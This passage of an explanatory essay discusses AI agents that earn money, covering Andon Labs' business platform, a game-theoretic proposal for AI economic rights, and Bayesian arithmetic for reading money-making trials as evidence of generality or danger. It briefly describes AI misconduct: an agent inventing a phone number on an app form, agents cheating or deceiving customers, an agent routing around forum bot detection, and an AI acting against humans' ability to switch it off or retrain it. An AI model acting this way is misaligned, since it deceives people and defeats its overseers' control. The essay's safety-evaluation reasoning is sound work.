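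Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and says that strong automated monitoring has to come first. A technews writer found this too vague, and pointed out that people other than researchers may use a public tool and that the same features could help automate fraud. For now, Pion is a preview with a waiting list, so Andon Labs can choose its users. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the company chooses them and what it does when its monitoring detects a problem.

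Andon Labs also has a business interest in AI-run companies. The startup investor Y Combinator backs it, and in its profile on the investor's site the company promises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that people in the loop provide "a mirage". In one job advertisement, it predicts that by 2027 AI models will need no software around them except safety protocols to align and control them. Petersson has said the aim is to automate every part of an organization, according to Observer. The company also has ties to the developers whose models it judges. It was an outside evaluator of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Latent Space's *Reality*.

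Andon Labs' commercial interests do not make its results false. A company that only wanted to sell Pion would be unlikely to advertise that its own shop and café lose money. The interests matter more for its argument that such systems are coming regardless. Wen's Automaton shows that other people would build them anyway, but a ready-made platform with banking and a phone line makes it easier for more people to do so. Andon Labs is betting that what it learns will justify the extra risk, and it would profit from the platform's success whether or not that proves true.

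### Letting AIs earn lawfully

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think an AI with its own income might be less dangerous. In their 2024 paper AI Rights for Human Safety, they propose that the law should let sufficiently capable AIs with goals of their own make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. These rights are meant to protect humans, and the argument for them does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

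They start from a conflict between humans and an AI with different goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means switching the AI off or changing its goals through retraining. For the AI, it means trying to take away humans' ability to do either. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, with the humans' listed first in each pair.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
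|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and the AI each get one more point by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point, though each would have got 3 by keeping the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a worse result for both.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can change these payoffs. If an AI can sell its work and keep the money, it loses future income if it attacks its customers, and humans lose a useful supplier if they switch it off. Suppose trade adds 2 points for each side as long as there is peace. Peace is then worth 5, while a surprise attack is still worth 4, so neither side wants to attack first. They think a simple promise not to switch AIs off would work less well, because humans would have little reason to keep it.

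Trade does not remove the danger completely, even in this example. A side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting, so it could attack out of fear and start a conflict that neither side wants. The rights would help only if each side believed the other would respect them.

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that a very capable AI could gain by trading with people even if it did everything better than they do. This answers a common objection that such an AI would have no reason to trade. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or inspect 10 warehouses in an hour, while a person can write one program or inspect one warehouse. In the time the AI takes to inspect a warehouse, it could write 10 programs, so it would gain by paying a person anything less than the value of 10 programs to do the inspection.

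This answer works as long as the AI's time is scarce. If it could cheaply run another copy of itself to inspect the warehouses, it would pay a person no more than the copy costs, which might not be enough to live on. An AI that could safely seize what it wanted might also do that instead of trading. The case for economic rights therefore seems strongest for AIs that are useful and somewhat dangerous but still depend on people, and weaker for AIs vastly superior to people, which worry many safety researchers most.

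People would also need to be able to recognize a bad bargain. In a trial at Anthropic in April 2026, Claude agents negotiated 186 sales, worth about $4,000 in total, for 69 employees. The company ran four versions of the marketplace, and some agents clearly got better deals than others, but the participants could not tell. This suggests that most of the gains might go to whichever side has the better negotiator. It does not refute Salib and Goldstein, because a person can still gain from a poor bargain.

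Salib and Goldstein's proposal conflicts with Suleyman's advice that companies should not build AI that earns money and owns assets. Suleyman thinks an AI with its own money would compete for resources, while Salib and Goldstein think it would have something to lose. Nobody has tested either view, because the agents in the trials did not own what they earned. Even Wen's Automaton, which pays its bills from its own wallet, has no legal right to the money in it.

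## What a pass or a failure is evidence for

Two people who agree on every fact about a money-making trial can still disagree about what it proves, because they started with different expectations. Even if they agree on that, they can disagree about what to do, because a mistake would be worse for one of them. Simple arithmetic helps to separate these disagreements. Nobody has measured most of the probabilities involved, so the numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

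### How far a result should move the odds

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a result:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the agent is general ÷ chance of the result if it is not)

Suppose a general agent would pass Suleyman's test 50% of the time, while an agent with one narrow trick or a lot of human help would pass 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that an agent is general by 10 (50/5), and a failure roughly halves them (50/95).

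If a pass multiplies the odds that an agent is general by 10, a skeptic who started at odds of 1 to 40 would reach 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Someone who started at even odds would reach 10 to 1, or 91%. The skeptic can still think the agent probably isn't general without changing the standard after the fact, as long as they admit that the claim has become much more likely.

The strength of a pass as evidence depends mostly on how often agents that are not general would also pass. If they passed 25% of the time instead of 5%, a pass would only double the odds that the agent is general. How much a failure shows depends more on how often general agents fail. Suleyman's target is so high that a general agent might pass only 10% of the time, in which case a failure would barely lower the odds, multiplying them by 90/95.

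### How often luck produces a pass

An agent with no skill could pass 10% of the time by staking its whole $100,000 on a fair bet that pays $1 million one time in ten. No other series of fair bets could do better, because fair bets leave the average balance at $100,000. If more than a tenth of such agents reached $1 million and none fell below zero, the average would be higher than that.

The general result is called Ville's inequality. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on analyzing neural data, gives another case, in which a gambler playing a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding more than 20 times the starting amount, however long the game goes on.

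By the same reasoning, a small profit proves little. In a fair game, an agent trying to turn $100,000 into $110,000 could succeed up to 91% of the time by raising its bets after each loss and stopping as soon as it was ahead. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that this method often works in the short or medium term, which leads novice gamblers to think they can beat the odds. They propose measuring the evidence that the odds are wrong by how many times a bettor multiplies the money. A tenfold gain is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent had some advantage, though the advantage could be fraud or a single trick.

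Luck becomes a bigger problem when many people try. If 20 unskilled agents each made the one-in-ten bet, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. An easy check is to add up all the accounts. If one agent reached $1 million and the other 19 lost everything, the group would have turned a combined $2 million into $1 million.

Reporting matters just as much with the earlier figures, a 50% chance of passing for a general agent and 5% for a narrow one. Suppose a company ran 20 trials of an agent and announced only that at least one had passed. A narrow agent would pass at least once in 20 trials 64% of the time, so the announcement would multiply the odds of generality by about 1.6, while a pass in a single trial would multiply them by 10. If the company also reported 19 failures, the result would count heavily against generality, because a general agent should have passed about ten times.

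Three passes in three planned trials would be much more convincing, since unskilled gamblers would manage that once in a thousand attempts. But this assumes the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one model may not be. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of AI-designed trading strategies, reports that three of five runs of the same model produced nearly identical best strategies. If such a strategy happened to suit the market that year, all three runs would do well.

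### What trading results show about luck

An agent could try to pass the shorter version of Suleyman's test by trading shares, the area where researchers have studied luck most carefully. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had agents trade 56 large US stocks over three past periods: a rally, a bear market, and a crash with its rebound. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

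Six models made 91 runs, and none had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks would have earned. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. The models were small or mid-sized, so the strongest ones might do better. Anyone who had seen only a good run in a rising market could easily have mistaken it for skill.

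Researchers can rerun a test on past prices as often as they like, but the model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved during 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for the period after its training data ended. A live trial avoids this problem, but nobody can repeat it under the same conditions.

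Repeating a test also can't correct for choices that researchers made by looking at the results. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found none that had fully dealt with this problem. The developers of the trading system FinMem ran five repeated trials, but they had chosen the risk setting that earned the most during the test. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a check in which FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when the test period was changed slightly and trading costs were included.

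A full report of a money-making trial should therefore include abandoned products, discarded instructions and practice runs. Testers should also name the success condition in advance. In May, Landymore (2026) wrote in Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent at the Stockholm café was "inexorably driving it out of business". Three days later, PYMNTS reported that business had boomed. Both writers could support their headlines, because the café had plenty of sales for a new business but was quickly running out of money.

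### Why a signpost makes a poor alarm

People use a signpost to settle an argument, so it should rarely give a false pass, and a strict test suits it best. An alarm should rarely miss a real danger, even if that means some false alarms, so an easy test suits it better. These invented figures illustrate the difference.

| Test | Passes if the agent has the ability | Passes if it doesn't | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
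|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: turn $100,000 into $1 million three times, lawfully and without help | 10% | 0.1% | × 100 | × 0.9 |
| Easy: cover a week's running costs while a person holds the account | 95% | 40% | × 2.4 | × 0.08 |

Passing the strict test would persuade almost anyone that an agent is capable, but nine out of ten capable agents fail it, so a failure would not reassure a safety evaluator. A failure on the easy test would be very reassuring, while a pass would only be a reason to look more closely.

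Some researchers who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly also see the value of early warning. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, argue that a test meant to provide it should measure the best an agent can do, with people helping it past incidental obstacles, rather than its average performance. They had an agent build a simple breathing app and take it through Apple's review process. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of its login details, and it made up a phone number for the application form.

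This result fell just short of full autonomy. The researchers still considered it enough of a warning to tell Apple a month before they published, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps in the same way.

### Where to set the alarm

Let p be the probability that a model can support itself. F is the cost of taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and M is the cost of failing to take them when they were needed. Precautions have an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Precautions are the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which happens when p is above

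p* = F/(F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1/20, or 5%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that in medicine, the same formula gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. The formula compares the harm of treating a healthy patient with the benefit of treating a sick one. Doctors have not used it widely because its cut-offs often seem implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice.

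Suppose that after a pass there is a 20% probability that the agent can support itself and a 20% probability that it is general. If the developer's cut-off for taking precautions is 5%, it should take them. The skeptic can still reasonably believe that the agent isn't general, since the chance of that is 80%. Even if the skeptic had to decide whether to concede publicly, the cut-off would be 50%, assuming that conceding wrongly and refusing wrongly were equally bad.

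The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from the probability at which someone would act how bad they consider a miss relative to a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a developer that saw a 20% chance of self-support and did nothing would be treating a miss as at most four times as bad as a false alarm.

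M should include only the harm that the precautions would prevent. If they work half the time, M is half as large and the cut-off in the example rises from 5% to about 10%. Each precaution also has its own F, and so its own cut-off. Monitoring an agent's payments more closely might be worthwhile at a probability of 1%, while canceling a product might not be at 20%.

Developers also have a reason to choose a high cut-off, because false alarms hurt them, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also recommends using estimates of AI risk to inform a threshold but not to determine it, because they are still unreliable.

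### Details that change what a pass means

The same detail can make a pass weaker evidence of generality but stronger evidence of dangerous capability, or the reverse.

| Detail of the pass | As evidence of generality | As evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke the law | Weaker, because fraud can replace a good product | No weaker, because stolen money also pays for servers |
| People corrected its decisions | Much weaker | Weaker, unless other users could give similar help |
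| People only opened its accounts | Almost unchanged | Weaker, because they can close them |
| The developer runs the model | Unchanged | Weaker, because the developer can withdraw it |
| Anyone can download the model | Unchanged | Stronger |
| The agent deceived customers | Somewhat weaker, because the income may not last | Stronger, because it shows a harmful propensity |
| It passed once in many attempts | Much weaker | Less affected, because someone could launch many copies |

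Running Unattended, the company run by the agent Tally, bans spam and fake reviews because cheating would make its result "worthless". That is a good rule for a test of generality. But if an agent reached the target by cheating, a safety evaluator would learn that it can get money and is willing to break its rules to do so.

Human help can be hard to see from the accounts alone. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Andon Market was down $62,000 after about four months. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation", because the agent forgets things. If the shop later made a profit, she would deserve some of the credit.

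Luck also affects the two readings differently. If an agent won $1 million on a single bet, the win would be almost no evidence of generality. But the money would pay to run a private copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash for more than ten years with no further income, at the recent price of $259 a day for renting two H200 chips.

### Failures caused by blocked accounts

How strongly a failure counts against generality depends on its cause. Suppose that websites and banks block 80% of all agents, whatever their ability, and that the rest pass at the original rates of 50% for general agents and 5% for narrow ones. A general agent would then pass 10% of the time and a narrow one 1%. A pass would still multiply the odds of generality by 10, but a failure would multiply them by 90/99, or 0.91, instead of 0.53. If it were clear from the logs that a block was the only cause, the failure should not change the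 odds.

By contrast, an agent might fail through poor judgment, such as by knowingly selling below cost. If narrow agents were seven times as likely as general ones to go broke this way, the failure would divide the odds that the agent is general by seven. It would also make it less likely that the agent could support itself, because an agent that makes such mistakes would waste its money whatever server it ran on.

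For a safety evaluator, a blocked account is a real obstacle to the agent, but it depends on how banks and websites behave and could disappear without any change to the model. In Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour trial, the agent got permission to advertise its app on a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome, but the site's bot detection stopped it. The agent got around the block by asking the forum's founder to post the advertisement, which he agreed to do.

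Many failures have mixed causes. In the same trial, the web browser used up all the computer's memory and crashed the system, and the agent lost three hours. A better setup might have prevented this, but the agent had full control of the machine and never detected the problem, so the failure was partly the agent's.

Testers can separate the causes by removing the block and running the trial again, or by having a person get the agent past it and recording the help. They should also publish the logs. Kapoor and colleagues could see in their logs that the agent had changed how it worked partway through, cutting its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple's approval of the app could not have shown this, though it bears directly on whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own costs.

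### Would such a sensitive alarm ring constantly?

A 5% cut-off allows up to 19 false alarms for every real one, but a high rate of false alarms can be sensible, as *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) shows. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Up to 99% of its escapes could then be unnecessary.

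Unlike the animal, however, people get tired of responding to alarms. *An Online Anomaly Detection Approach for Fault Detection on Fire Alarm Systems* warns that frequent false alarms make people less sensitive to real ones. F should therefore include the attention lost with each false alarm.

It is better to use a cheap test to decide which models need an expensive one. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 models tested could support themselves. The easy test in the earlier table would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag 392 others. Only 4.6% of the flagged models would be able to support themselves, which is just below the cut-off, so a flag would justify more testing but not yet the full precautions.

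Suppose the next test caught 90% of the capable models and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the easy test. It would leave about 56 models, of which 17, or 30%, would be capable, well above the cut-off. But the two tests together would miss about three capable models instead of one, so the second test also has to be sensitive.

### Is lawful, supervised profit irrelevant to danger?

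An agent that sells useful products under supervision has done nothing wrong, and its profit is weak evidence about what it would do unsupervised. But the worry is about what agents can do as well as what they are inclined to do. An agent needs some way to get money to support itself, so a model that can support itself should be more likely to make a lawful profit than one that can't.

Suppose a model that could support itself would make a profit under supervision 60% of the time, and one that couldn't would do so 20% of the time. A profit then triples the odds that the model can support itself. If the probability was 2% beforehand, it rises to about 6%, just above a 5% cut-off. The right response might be to protect the model's weights better and test whether it can obtain computing power, while letting the business continue as usual.

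The objection is right in one situation, when earlier tests have already shown that a model is good at business and the remaining doubt is whether it could keep servers running after its developer tried to stop it. Another month of lawful profit would add almost no evidence about that, so the evaluator should test directly whether the model can keep the servers running.
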